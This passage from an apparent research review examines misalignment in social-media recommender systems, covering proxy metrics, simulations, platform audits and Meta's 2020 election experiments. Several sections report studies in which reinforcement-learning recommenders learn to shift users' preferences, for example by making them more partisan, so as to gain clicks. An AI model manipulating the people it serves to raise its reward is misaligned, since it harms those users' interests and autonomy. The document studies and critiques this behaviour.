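In this example, the loss stops at 14.1 because reducing diversity below zero would free no more resources. Harm can be unlimited only if the omitted attributes can keep falling and keep freeing resources, which is a strong assumption about a feed, since it can take at most 24 hours of a person's day. The theorem is more convincing about the direction of the effect than about its size, and it can't be used to tell whether a real platform has passed the turning point.

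Companies also change their metrics, as X does when it adjusts its weights. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that regular updates can keep welfare rising if the machine moves in small steps, wastes no resources, and always works on the attributes that matter most at the time, which designers then have to identify. Another remedy is to stop the machine from affecting anything the metric omits, but the researchers acknowledge that this is hard when there are many omissions and some are unknown.

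### Changing the user instead of the feed

A recommender can get more clicks by predicting people's interests better or by making their interests easier to predict. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, warns of the second in his book *Human Compatible*. In a passage that Ashton and Franklin (2022) quote, he writes that the algorithm "learns how to modify the state of its environment", here the user's mind, to increase its reward.

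A recommender that optimises only for the next click has no incentive to change its users, because the benefit of changing them comes later. The warning about systems changing their users therefore applies most directly to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to maximise its total reward over a series of actions.

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) found that designing a system to value only immediate reward may not reliably stop it from acting for future reward. In one test, a program repeatedly chose whether to cooperate or defect. Cooperating lost it half a point immediately but gained it a point in the next round. The researchers set the program to value only the current round, so it should always have defected, and with ordinary training it did. They then added an outer loop that trained many copies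 at once and regularly replaced the worst performers with the best. Programs trained this way often cooperated, because the selection favoured those whose earlier cooperation had raised their later scores. Another common method, Q-learning, produced cooperation 80–90% of the time in three of five runs without any outer loop.

Krueger and colleagues repeated the comparison with a simulated news recommender. They built it so that showing an article increased a user's interest in its topic, and users became more or less loyal depending on how much they liked the top story. The outer loop made the recommender's predictions more accurate, but it also made users' interests drift further and the mix of users change faster. After a few hundred steps, one type of user usually made up the whole audience. The extra drift appeared only in recommenders that were more than 60% accurate, so weaker systems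 might pass a safety test that stronger ones would fail. Moving the programs between copies of the environment, so that none could benefit from its own earlier choices, fixed the problem in the simple tests but not in the news simulation.

A company that runs several versions of a feed for weeks and keeps the most engaging one is doing something similar to this outer loop, though with far fewer rounds of selection. It could end up with a version that changes users even if nobody designed that version to plan ahead.

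Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, simulated a system that plans ahead. It made 30 recommendations to each user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A "strong left" user started with a 40% chance of clicking on the left-wing source and a 10% chance for each of the others. The researchers assumed that seeing posts from the opposing side makes people more partisan, and so more likely to click on their own side's posts, up to a maximum chance of 75%.

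The system learned to use roughly the first quarter of the sequence to identify the user's politics. In the second quarter, it mostly showed left-wing users right-wing posts, which they rarely clicked on. It then got more clicks from these users because they had become more partisan. It used some form of this strategy on every type of user except centrists.

Suppose eight opposing posts, each with a 10% chance of a click, raise the click rate on later posts from 40% to 75%. Over 30 recommendations, the honest strategy gets 30 × 0.4 = 12 clicks, and the manipulative one gets 8 × 0.1 + 22 × 0.75 = 17.3. Over 10 recommendations, the honest strategy gets 4 clicks and the manipulative one 2.3. With these numbers, manipulation gets more clicks only if the system plans at least 15 recommendations ahead. If opposing posts did not make people more partisan, it would never get more clicks.

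Kasirzadeh and Evans call this *user tampering*. By their definition, a system exploits user tampering if, in at least one situation, it recommends something different from what it would have learned to recommend, with the same training, in a world where recommendations could not affect preferences. They doubt there is a quick fix. A company could reward the system using a fixed model of the user's past preferences, but someone who then developed a real interest in politics would still see very little political content.

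Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, proposed a penalty that allows some change in users' preferences. Their method trains a model on users' past choices and uses it to predict how a new recommender would alter their preferences before anyone deploys it. The recommender then earns reward for choices that users would also have valued under both their initial preferences and those they would have developed with a random feed, which is a rough substitute for having no recommender.

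In their simulation, users became more predictable when their preferences moved to certain points, which gave the recommender a reason to push them there. These were the results, with higher scores better:

| Recommender | Engagement | Choices valued by initial preferences | Choices valued by random-feed preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Planning ahead | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
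| Short-sighted, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Planning ahead, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Users of the unpenalised planning system ended up with choices that had slightly negative value when judged by their original preferences. The short-sighted system moved users in the same direction to a lesser extent, so planning makes the problem worse but is not its only cause.

The penalty reduced the planning system's engagement by about 30%, though Carroll and colleagues describe the loss as slight. The improvement in the last two columns is also less impressive than it looks, because the researchers trained the penalised systems on those same measures. More encouragingly, a system trained only on the learned model of users, without access to the "real" simulated ones, did almost as well. A random feed is still an odd standard for healthy change. If good recommendations teach someone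 to love opera, their tastes end up far from where a random feed would have left them, and the penalty would count that against the recommender.

### How far ahead deployed systems plan

X's published scoring formula adds up predicted reactions to one post at a time, so it does not plan ahead, but some other companies' systems do. *RecoMind* (2025) describes a reinforcement learning system that plans across a single session on a video platform. In a test on 40 million users, it increased the number of videos watched by 8.85% and views of at least ten seconds by 15.81% compared with a system that considered only the next step. The paper presents this as a gain in satisfaction, though a ten-second view is weak evidence of that.

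*Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2025) describes a system at the Chinese video company Kuaishou that learns to build lasting relationships between viewers and the people who post. In a test on more than 20 million users of a live-streaming feed, where viewers can send paid gifts, the system raised revenue by 38.64%. On Kuaishou's short-video feed, it raised average watch time by 0.131% and weekly retention by 0.021%, an increase described in the paper as highly significant for a platform of that size.

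Some deployed systems therefore plan far enough ahead for Russell's argument to apply to quick changes in preferences. A session of short videos can easily exceed 15 items, long enough to give someone a taste for a new kind of video. Political opinions probably change over months, and a system would have to distinguish its own slow effect on them from everything else in a person's life. In 2022 Carroll and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet measured how much manipulative influence occurs in practice. The companies' better engagement figures for planning systems do not fill that gap, because they cover viewing, spending and return visits, which cannot show whether anyone's preferences changed.

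### From one user to a society

These models all describe a recommender's effect on individual users. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (Lerman, 2026) also considers the effect on society. Lerman defines "functional misalignment" as a mismatch between the predictable behaviour that an algorithm optimises and the human goals that its predictions are supposed to serve. Fast emotional reactions are more frequent and more consistent from person to person than considered judgements, so a system trained to predict behaviour learns mostly about those reactions. The content it recommends then produces more data of the same kind. Lerman argues that, across millions of users, this leads to polarisation, hostility between groups and distorted ideas of what other people think.

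The best evidence Lerman cites for the feedback loop comes from MusicLab, an experiment in which people chose among songs by unknown artists. When researchers ranked the songs by earlier downloads, a few dominated. Which songs dominated varied widely between groups that had started out identical, and quality was a poor predictor of success.

Lerman offers a framework, with no formal model or new data. She attributes political hostility, eating disorders and unfair music charts to one underlying cause, and each link needs its own evidence. She acknowledges that researchers still dispute whether social media causes mental health problems. The claim that reactions are easier to predict than considered judgements is the most useful part, because a platform could test it by comparing how well its models predict clicks with how well they predict survey answers.

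Carvalho (2022), in *Modelling the Recommender Alignment Problem*, simulated a small society whose members play a game with their neighbours in a network. Each member is either a cooperator or a defector. A member does better by defecting in any single encounter, but everyone does better if all cooperate. Members sometimes copy more successful neighbours, and they can ask a recommender to replace a neighbour who defects. Carvalho measured engagement by the number of these requests and the good of society by the final share of cooperators.

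Someone surrounded by cooperators stops asking for new contacts, so a recommender gets more requests by supplying defectors. Systems trained to maximise requests generally left few cooperators, except in networks of 30 people, where about half cooperated. The apparently fair rule of recommending cooperators to cooperators and defectors to defectors also did badly. It produced less cooperation than recommending people at random, perhaps because defectors no longer met anyone who might change them.

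Carvalho then let people switch recommenders by copying better-off neighbours, in networks of 1,000. Training at that size was too expensive, so simple rules stood in for the trained systems: the "aligned" recommender suggested random cooperators, and the "engagement" recommender suggested anyone at random. These are averages over 30 runs:

| Recommenders present | Final share of cooperators |
|---|---|
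| Engagement only | 6% |
| Aligned only | 52% |
| 90% engagement, 10% aligned at the start | 47% |

In the mixed case, the aligned recommender grew from 10% of users to about 56%. Carvalho concludes that competition generally made this society better off. The result is suggestive, but the losing recommender was random rather than trained to retain users. Simulated users also kept all their contacts when they switched, whereas people who leave a real social network usually leave friends behind. For real competition to have the same effect, people may need to be able to switch recommenders while staying on the same platform.

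### Whether people would leave a feed they regret

Carvalho's competition result relates to a common defence of current practice, which is that people eventually abandon products that make them worse off, so a company that wants long-term retention has to look after its users even if it cares only about money. Some evidence supports this. *Hesitation and Tolerance in Recommender Systems* (2024) reports that changing how training treats signs that users were merely putting up with an item improved retention and reduced users' wasted effort. Pinterest has begun to predict whether people will return to the images they save, which probably reflects usefulness better than a click does. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) reports that this raised clicks on revisited images by 0.95% to 1.42% in a two-month test with about 12 million users in each group.

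The model by Kleinberg and colleagues shows how far the defence goes. Suppose the value of people's alternatives (W) varies evenly from 0.5 to 1.5 points, with v = 2 and q = 0.5 as before:

| Moreishness (p) | People who visit | Items per visitor | Items per person, counting those who stay away | Welfare per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.4 | 100% | 2.67 | 2.67 | 1.33 |
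| 0.6 | 64% | 3.5 | 2.25 | 0.72 |
| 0.75 | 30% | 5 | 1.5 | 0.23 |

A company that measures only how long visitors stay will keep making the feed harder to stop using, even as its audience shrinks. A company that also counts people who no longer visit will stop at p = 0.4, just before people start leaving. That avoids the worst outcomes, but its users are still a third worse off than they could be. Retention guarantees only that people do at least as well as they would elsewhere, even if a better feed is feasible.

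Even that guarantee depends on how accurately users forecast. If W is 1 and p is 0.8, but a user believes p is 0.5, they will expect a welfare of 1 but get 6 items and a welfare of −2. Experience should correct the mistake, though perhaps slowly if bad evenings are mixed with good ones. People whose friends are all on one platform have poorer alternatives, so they will accept lower welfare. Carvalho also raises the possibility of a "bait and switch", in which a recommender serves people well until it dominates and then exploits them, but does not simulate it.

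A short test can also miss slow changes in how people respond to a feed. *Multi-Decoder OneRec* (2026) reports a seven-day test on the video app Kwai in Brazil, in which a new system raised usage time by 0.37% and the number of users who returned on the seventh day by 0.19%. A test of that length would not show whether users grow tired of the feed over a year.

Retention is no guide to harm done to people who never use the product. It is also no guide when the system has changed what users want, because they may then happily keep using something they would once have rejected.

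Some theoretical work assumes that keeping users is the same as serving them. In *Modeling Churn in Recommender Systems with Aggregated Preferences* (2025), for example, users leave as soon as they dislike an item, and welfare is defined as the number of items they like. *Algorithmic Content Selection and the Impact of User Disengagement* (2024) is more realistic because users can leave and come back, and revenue can conflict with engagement.

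### What the models cannot establish

The simulations of preference change cannot show that real people change in these ways, because the researchers wrote the changes into the simulated users. Krueger and colleagues say so explicitly, and Carroll and colleagues chose a setting in which a planning system could gain from manipulating users. The simulations do show that ordinary training methods can find and use an opportunity for manipulation if one exists.

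The models also leave the size of any effect unknown. The estimate of lost welfare depends heavily on a feed's moreishness, which nobody can read from a real feed's engagement data. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest asking people how they feel after sessions of different lengths. In their model, longer sessions leave people better off if items are worth more than twice the alternative and real interest tends to outlast impulse (q greater than p), and worse off if both conditions are reversed. A platform could look for either pattern in its own surveys.

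User tampering is harder to detect because its definition refers to a world where recommendations don't affect preferences. An experiment could provide partial evidence by assigning people to a planning or a short-sighted recommender for several months, then giving everyone the same feed and comparing what they choose. A difference between the groups would show that the recommenders had changed people's tastes differently, but not that the change was bad for them.

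The models also leave out most of the context in which a ranking operates. Apart from the imitating neighbours in Carvalho's model, nobody in them adapts their behaviour to what the recommender rewards. Creators on real platforms do, so a small change in the ranking could alter what millions of people post.

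## Audits of what deployed systems show people

Researchers use audits to test whether real feeds favour the material that a poorly chosen metric would favour, because the simulations cannot show this. In the most useful audits, researchers also ask users what they think of the posts.

### Twitter's ranking against a chronological feed

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, tested two possible explanations for why angry posts get more engagement. People may choose to follow angry accounts, or they may want the angrier posts from the accounts they follow and have no way to ask for them. The study compared each user's ranked feed with a chronological one from the same accounts, which rules out the first explanation, and asked users about every post to test the second.

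In February 2023, researchers recruited 806 American Twitter users through a crowd-working site. A browser extension copied the first ten posts of each person's engagement-ranked feed and covered the page so that nobody saw them early. At the same time, the researchers requested the ten latest posts from the accounts each person followed. Participants then saw both sets mixed in random order. For each post, they rated the author's emotions and their own, and said whether they wanted to be shown posts like it. For political posts, they also said whether the author was hostile to the other side and how the post made them feel about each side.

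The table shows how the engagement-ranked feed differed from the chronological one. The unit is the standard deviation of each outcome in the chronological feed.

| Outcome | All posts | Political posts |
|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Partisanship of the post | not asked | +0.24 |
| Hostility to the author's political opponents | not asked | +0.24 |
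| Reader's feelings about the opposing side | not asked | −0.17 |
| Reader's feelings about their own side | not asked | +0.08 |
| Wanting to see posts like it | +0.06 | −0.18 |

An earlier version of *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* reports that 62% of the political posts in the ranked feed expressed anger and 46% expressed hostility to the other side, compared with 52% and 38% in the chronological feed. The accounts people followed therefore already supplied about five angry posts in every ten political ones, and the ranking added about one more.

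The last row of the table is the best evidence here for premise 3, that the metric departs from what people value. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the ranked feed. Yet people liked the political posts it chose less than those in a list of the newest posts. Across all posts, they slightly preferred the ranked feed, so the ranking presumably did better on other subjects.

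Milli and colleagues expected the ranked feed to leave readers happier and less angry, because platforms test whether their rankings bring users back. Readers did report more happiness, but also more anger, sadness and anxiety.

Separate labels of the posts by OpenAI's GPT-4 showed the same overall pattern, so the results probably do not depend on how participants read other people's tone. The participants were younger than Twitter users in a national survey and more often Democrats (56% against 43%). They judged only the first ten posts in each feed, although another audit found that users saw about 30 in a session.

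The chronological feed is also an imperfect baseline. People often follow accounts that the ranking has shown them, and people who post may have learned to write what it promotes. Both effects would make the two feeds more alike, so the audit could understate how much the ranking has changed what people see.

### Reordering the same posts by stated preference

Milli and colleagues also used the survey answers to build a third feed. They gave a post 1 point if the user wanted to see posts like it, 0 if the user was indifferent and −1 if not. They kept the ten highest-scoring posts of the roughly twenty available, breaking ties at random. The posts in this feed were happier, less angry, less partisan and less hostile than those in the engagement-ranked feed.

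Nearly all of the fall in partisanship and hostility came from removing posts by the user's political opponents, including attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the opposing side were about as common as before, so people who say they want less hostility may mostly want less of it directed at their own side. The new feed did not detectably change how users felt about either side, compared with the engagement-ranked feed.

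When the researchers changed the rule to break ties in favour of posts without hostility, the feed contained far fewer hostile posts and no longer favoured the user's own side. Ties are common because the twenty posts have only three possible scores, so a platform could reduce hostility considerably without overruling anyone's stated preference.

These results come from a very small pool of posts, half of them selected by the engagement ranking. Users might welcome civil posts from their opponents, but the pool may have held few of them. Asking about one post at a time can also miss what users want from a whole feed, since someone might reject each opposing post and still want a feed that contained a few. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), young adults judged a feed as a whole and considered its balance of perspectives.

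### Posts that conflict with a user's values

Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, compared feeds with people's general values instead of their opinions of particular posts. They used a scale by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, which researchers have validated across cultures. It has 19 values, including caring, tradition and hedonism, which fall into four broad groups:

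- self-transcendence, such as caring for others and protecting nature
- conservation, such as tradition, obeying rules and the security of society
- openness to change
- self-enhancement

In September and October 2024, 715 American X users completed the survey and installed a browser extension that collected their "Following" and "For You" feeds. The sample matched the national population on ethnicity, gender and party. A language model, trained on human judgements, labelled the values each post expressed. The researchers estimated which values made a post from a followed account more likely to appear in "For You".

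They measured alignment with a rank correlation, which is 1 if two lists put the values in the same order, 0 if the orders are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other. The table shows how closely each item matched users' own values.

| Compared with users' own values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Posts by accounts they follow | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| What the ranking amplified | −0.23 | −0.04 |
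| What users thought it amplified | 0.03 | 0.16 |
| Posts they liked | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Posts they reposted | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Posts they replied to | −0.07 | 0.06 |

People followed accounts that broadly shared their values, but the ranking tended to amplify posts that did not. The average correlation for amplification was weak (−0.15). In a second study, Epstein and colleagues again found a negative correlation for Democrats (−0.20) but a slightly positive one for Republicans (0.04), so the evidence of a mismatch is much stronger for Democrats.

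The ranking boosted conservation values most and demoted self-transcendence values. The amplification figures appear to be averages across users. If so, a system that promoted tradition and obedience to rules in everyone's feed would look misaligned for anybody who ranks those values low, even if it had learned nothing about that person. The correlations do not establish the claim in the opening line of 404 Media's report that the algorithm "learns what you hate".

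Epstein and colleagues offer a similar explanation. People like and repost what they agree with, but they also reply to posts to argue. Since X weighted replies far more heavily than likes, a few angry replies could bring a user many more posts like the ones they argued with. Democrats may be more exposed to this loop because they replied to posts that conflicted with their values, while Republicans replied to posts slightly closer to theirs. Epstein told 404 Media that the difference might also arise because X carries more right-wing content, but did not want to speculate further.

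Stanford's *How ‘For You’ feeds amplify outrage* overstates the explanation when it reports that users engage more with content they disagree with. In the paper, that pattern appears only in Democrats' replies, and all replies together made up 6.8% of engagement. The data on individual behaviour are also thin, with 961 recorded actions by 149 people. If 6.8% of those actions were replies, the analysis of replies rests on about 65 of them. Epstein and colleagues say the explanation still needs a causal test.

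Nikita Bier, by then X's former head of product, gave the study some support by writing in response that the reply predictor had been the largest cause of people seeing "ragebait", and that the company had known this. Bier added that favouring replies to friends had since cut ragebait by an order of magnitude, but gave no data. The admission is more persuasive than the claimed improvement because it was against the company's interest.

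Researchers have built tools that rerank a feed by the user's chosen values, and *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) found that the resulting order was uncorrelated with X's own ranking.

### News quality and engagement on seven platforms

Mosleh, Allen and Rand (2025), in *Divergent patterns of engagement with partisan and low-quality news*, studied nearly 11 million posts linking to news sites, made in January 2024 on X, Bluesky, Truth Social, Gab, GETTR, Mastodon and LinkedIn. They rated each site's quality by combining the judgements of fact-checkers, journalists and academics. They then compared posts by the same person, so differences between people in follower numbers or writing skill could not explain the result.

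Mosleh and colleagues found that, on all seven platforms, a person's links to lower-quality sites drew more likes and reshares than the same person's links to better ones. The gap between the lowest and highest quality was about 7%. High-quality news still got far more engagement in total, because people posted much more of it. Conservative news did better on conservative platforms and liberal news on liberal ones, so neither had an advantage on every platform.

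A post can gain engagement without promotion, which is the extra exposure a ranking gives it, so this finding does not establish that algorithms promote bad journalism. Suppose a person posts two links and a chronological feed shows each to 1,000 followers. If one gets 100 likes and the other 107, the second has 7% more engagement even though the feed promoted neither.

Something like this seems to have happened on Mastodon, which has a chronological feed and where the association between low quality and engagement was particularly strong. On X, the only platform with data on views, lower-quality links got more views, but this association was only about a fifth as strong as the one with engagement. Either X's ranking gave these links little extra exposure for their engagement, or the people who reshare them have few followers.

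Mosleh and colleagues suggest that users' preferences may be responsible, rather than biased algorithms. These preferences were inferred from behavior, and nobody asked the users whether they were glad to have seen the links. A ranking that rewards likes and reshares could still promote the weaker source, so the study identifies a risk of engagement-based ranking, although it does not show that the ranking causes harm.

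The pattern also comes more from low engagement with well-known outlets, such as *The New York Times* and Reuters, than from unusual success by the worst sites. The ratings apply to whole sites, so a careful article on a low-rated site counts as low quality.

### Filter bubbles and rabbit holes

Critics accuse political recommendations of creating *filter bubbles*, which supply items similar to what someone has already chosen, and *rabbit holes*, which become more extreme as the person follows them. In 2018, the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci accused YouTube of creating rabbit holes, arguing that its recommendations constantly "up the stakes".

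The Twitter audit offers little support for a filter bubble. In the chronological feed, 48% of political posts came from the user's own side and 11% from the other. In the engagement-ranked feed, the shares were 50% and 16%, so the ranking increased exposure to opponents more than exposure to allies. Some of that extra exposure to opponents was probably hostile, which is not the kind that people worried about filter bubbles want.

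Early audits of YouTube often followed recommendations from a starting video without giving the system a viewing history. Most of the studies covered by *Systematic review*, an overview of research on YouTube and problematic content, did not account for personalisation. Those studies could show which videos YouTube linked together, but not what it would recommend to a particular viewer.

*Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations* (Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues, 2023) used 100,000 "sock puppets", automated accounts that imitate users. Each account watched 30 seconds of each of 100 videos from one of five political positions, then followed a trail of up to 20 recommendations. The researchers estimated each video's slant, on a scale from −1 (very left) to +1 (very right), by looking at which politicians and commentators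 were followed by the Twitter users who shared it.

YouTube recommended videos that matched an account's politics. The first item on the homepage leaned left for 77% of the very-left accounts and right for 82% of the very-right ones. But the matching videos barely became more extreme from the start of a recommendation trail to the end. Their average slant moved from −0.75 to −0.79 for the very-left accounts and from 0.77 to 0.79 for the very-right ones.

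Channels on a list of problematic sources never made up more than 2.5% of recommendations, yet over 32% of the accounts encountered at least one, as did up to 40% of the very-right accounts. This can happen because the chance of encountering at least one such channel grows with each recommendation in a trail. If each of 20 recommendations has an independent 2.5% chance of coming from such a channel, the chance of encountering at least one is 1 − 0.975²⁰, or about 40%. However, the list was broad and included channels classed as "Socialist" and "ReligiousConservative" as well as those promoting the QAnon conspiracy theory.

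Unlike a real person, a sock puppet accepts whatever comes next. *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (2023) describes a way to separate the system's influence from the viewer's. Several bots first watch the same videos that a real person watched. One bot then continues with that person's actual choices, while the others follow fixed rules, such as always taking the top recommendation. Any difference after the split comes from following the recommendations instead of the person's own choices. The researchers used the same method to show that YouTube's recommendations soon stopped reflecting a bot's extremist history once the bot switched to moderate videos.

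Studies of real viewing also suggest that viewers' own choices affect what they watch. *Examining the Role of YouTube Production and Consumption Dynamics* (2026) describes an "amplification paradox", in which audits find the system promoting extreme videos but people rarely watch them unless they already like such content. Most viewers of extreme channels reach them through subscriptions or links from other sites. This weakens the rabbit-hole account but does not rule it out, since a recommendation may have led someone to subscribe.

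Audits disagree about which way YouTube leans. One study had real users log in and follow set instructions, and found a centre-right bias in what YouTube recommended to all of them. Another study, *YouTube’s recommendation algorithm is left-leaning in the United States*, used 360 bots. Both could be accurate for the accounts, starting videos and dates they used, so neither safely supports a general claim about the platform.

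The most recent large audit concerns TikTok, where the feed depends less on whom people follow. Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections*, ran 323 sock puppet accounts over 27 weeks. Accounts that had watched Republican videos received about 11.5% more content favourable to their side than Democratic accounts did. Democratic accounts saw about 7.5% more content from the other side than Republican accounts did, mostly attacks on Democrats. Likes, views and follower counts did not explain the gap, but the researchers could not determine whether it came from TikTok's rules, the supply of videos or something else. They could classify only videos with English transcripts, about a quarter of all recommendations.

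*Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) reports that earlier audits of the platform were hard to reproduce and that their findings stayed valid only for a short time.

### Who sees a job advert

Seeing a job advert matters in itself, because people cannot apply for a vacancy they never hear about, whereas seeing political posts matters mainly if it affects what people think or feel.

For *Discrimination through optimization*, Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues (2019) bought job adverts on Facebook with identical targeting settings. In the most extreme cases, the audience was 90% male and 72% white for lumber jobs, 85% female for supermarket cashier jobs, and 75% Black for jobs at taxi companies. The skew, which the advertisers had not requested, came partly from Facebook's predictions of who would find each advert relevant.

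*Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads* (Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, 2021) tested whether the audiences differed because the jobs require different qualifications, as a company might argue. It paired adverts for similar jobs at employers whose workforces differ by sex. One pair sought delivery drivers for Domino's, where most drivers are men, and for Instacart, where more are women. On Facebook, men made up a larger share of the audience for the Domino's advert than for the Instacart one, while LinkedIn's delivery had no such skew. This contrast suggests that the skew is avoidable, which is relevant to premise 5. In 2024 the same researchers extended the method to education and found that Meta, Facebook's owner, showed adverts for some for-profit colleges disproportionately to Black users.

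These audits are among the clearest evidence of harm to people who did nothing to cause it. But they measure only who received an advert, so the number of people who missed a job as a result is unknown.

### Whether exposure changes anyone

Premise 2, that what people see affects what they feel, believe and do, needs other evidence. Milli and colleagues asked readers how each post made them feel about their opponents, but a feeling reported seconds after reading may not last until the next day.

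*Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) used a copy of YouTube's interface to test for changes in opinion. The four experiments involved a total of 8,883 people and used videos on gun control and the minimum wage. In three of them, participants chose up to five videos from recommendations that were either balanced (two from each side) or slanted (three from the same side as the last video and one from the other). In the fourth, the researchers assigned people to sequences of videos that either stayed at one level of extremity or became more extreme.

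Slanted recommendations changed what people watched and how long they stayed, but had no detectable polarising effect on their attitudes. This is stronger evidence against mass radicalisation than the audits provide, because the researchers made the recommendations more slanted than YouTube's own.

However, each session lasted only 15 to 30 minutes. Liu and colleagues do not rule out effects from years of viewing, or effects on a small number of susceptible people that an average would hide. A copy of a site also cannot reproduce a feed that someone uses every day among people they know, so Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested the political effects of X's ranking by changing the feeds of existing users.

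## Experiments that change a platform's own algorithm

Experiments on live platforms are rare because researchers usually need the company's help to change what its users see. The largest so far took place on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 US presidential election, nearly three years before the experiment on X. Meta, which owns both platforms, worked with 17 academics. *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, 2023) reports that Meta could reject a design only for legal, privacy or practical reasons, and could not censor the findings. According to *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023), the project's outside observer called the studies rigorous and transparent but thought Meta had set the agenda in ways that reduced the researchers' independence.

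### Three changes to Facebook and Instagram

From 24 September to 23 December 2020, the researchers changed the feeds of consenting American adults in three ways. Two of these were replacing the ranked feed with a chronological one and removing all reshared posts. Princeton SPIA's *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election* (2023) reports samples of about 23,000 people for each of these two changes on Facebook, and 21,000 for the chronological feed on Instagram.

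The remaining experiment tested the worry about echo chambers. Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, studied 23,377 Facebook users. In half of these users' feeds, they lowered the ranking of all posts from friends, Pages and groups that shared the user's politics, including posts that weren't about politics. They lowered it as far as they could without leaving some feeds nearly empty.

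The table compares each changed feed on Facebook with the normal one.

| | Chronological | No reshares | Fewer like-minded posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share from like-minded sources (normally 53.7%) | 48.1% | 51.1% | 36.2% |
| Share from opposing sources (normally 20.7%) | 18.7% | 19.7% | 27.9% |
| Content from untrustworthy sources | +69% | −31% | −28% |
| Time on Facebook | −21% | −5% | no clear change |

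The chronological feed reduced uncivil posts by 43% but increased political content by 15%. It also led participants to spend more time on TikTok and YouTube, according to Iyer.

None of the three changes had a detectable effect on issue polarisation or on *affective polarisation*, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own political side and towards the other. Nyhan and colleagues tested eight main attitudes and ruled out effects larger than 0.12 standard deviations on each. They also ran 272 tests on subgroups, such as people with extreme views or low digital literacy, and found no detectable effects after correcting for the number of tests.

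Removing reshares lowered people's knowledge of the news by 0.07 standard deviations. Reshared posts included more from trustworthy sources than from untrustworthy ones, so removing them reduced people's exposure to useful information as well as misinformation. A platform that judged the change only by exposure to untrustworthy sources would have counted it as a success.

A related experiment on nearly 63,000 people removed political adverts from some participants' feeds for six weeks before the election. *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* reports no detectable effect on polarisation, knowledge or turnout.

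### What a null result leaves open

Meta's president of global affairs, Nick Clegg, took the studies to show little evidence that social media causes harmful affective polarisation. A researcher quoted by Science Media Centre New Zealand pointed out that the academics had drawn a narrower conclusion, that changing the algorithm for a few months is unlikely to change political attitudes.

The changes were also smaller than they sound. In the like-minded experiment, participants with a normal feed saw an average of 143 posts a day from like-minded sources, and those with the changed feed saw 92. Only about 7% of the posts a typical Facebook user saw were about politics. If the same was true of the 51 removed posts, the experiment removed three or four like-minded political posts a day from each participant's feed. Participants could also still watch television, listen to the radio and talk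 to their friends.

Cunningham (2023) argues that small effects in these experiments could be consistent with a large effect on the country. The experiments ruled out effects on affective polarisation larger than about 0.03 standard deviations, but participants answered the surveys after only about six weeks on average. The experiments also changed individual participants' feeds but not those of their friends and family. Cunningham's rough guess is that the total effect of social media would be 10 or 20 times what such an experiment measures. An individual effect of 0.03 standard deviations would then correspond to a total effect of 0.3 to 0.6, which is between a quarter and just over half of the 1.1 by which affective polarisation grew in the United States over 40 years.

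This shows only that the experiments do not rule out a large effect. Cunningham doubts that social media caused most of the rise, because the rise began about 20 years before social media existed and, from 1996 to 2012, was fastest among the groups least likely to be online. Many other countries had no similar rise. These trends are better grounds for scepticism than the null results, because they cover the whole period and the whole population.

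### The emergency changes to Facebook's ranking

*Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues, September 2024) criticised the chronological-feed study, led by Andrew Guess of Princeton. Meta had introduced 63 temporary "break-glass" measures around the election to limit false claims of voter fraud. These measures changed the ranked feed that Guess's team used as a baseline, and the team's paper did not report them.

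The public knows the details of only a few of the measures. *We Know a Little About Meta's "Break Glass" Measures* (Jackson, 2024) draws on a leaked congressional memo that describes 12 of them. Jackson helped to write the memo. For example, Facebook demoted posts in proportion to its software's estimate of how likely they were to contain hate speech or incitement. It also demoted news publishers that it rated as low quality. Facebook withdrew several measures around the start of December and restored them after the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021.

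Using separate data from Meta, Bagchi and colleagues found that untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by about 24% after the election. Guess and colleagues reported that the ranked feed had a 40.9% lower share of untrustworthy content than the chronological one. If the emergency measures caused the whole 24% fall and applied throughout the experiment, the usual ranked feed's share would have been only about 22% lower than the chronological feed's (0.591 ÷ 0.76 = 0.78). The correction could be smaller, because the experiment began almost six weeks before the election, or larger, if a surge of election falsehoods offset part of the measures' effect. The two teams also defined untrustworthy sources differently.

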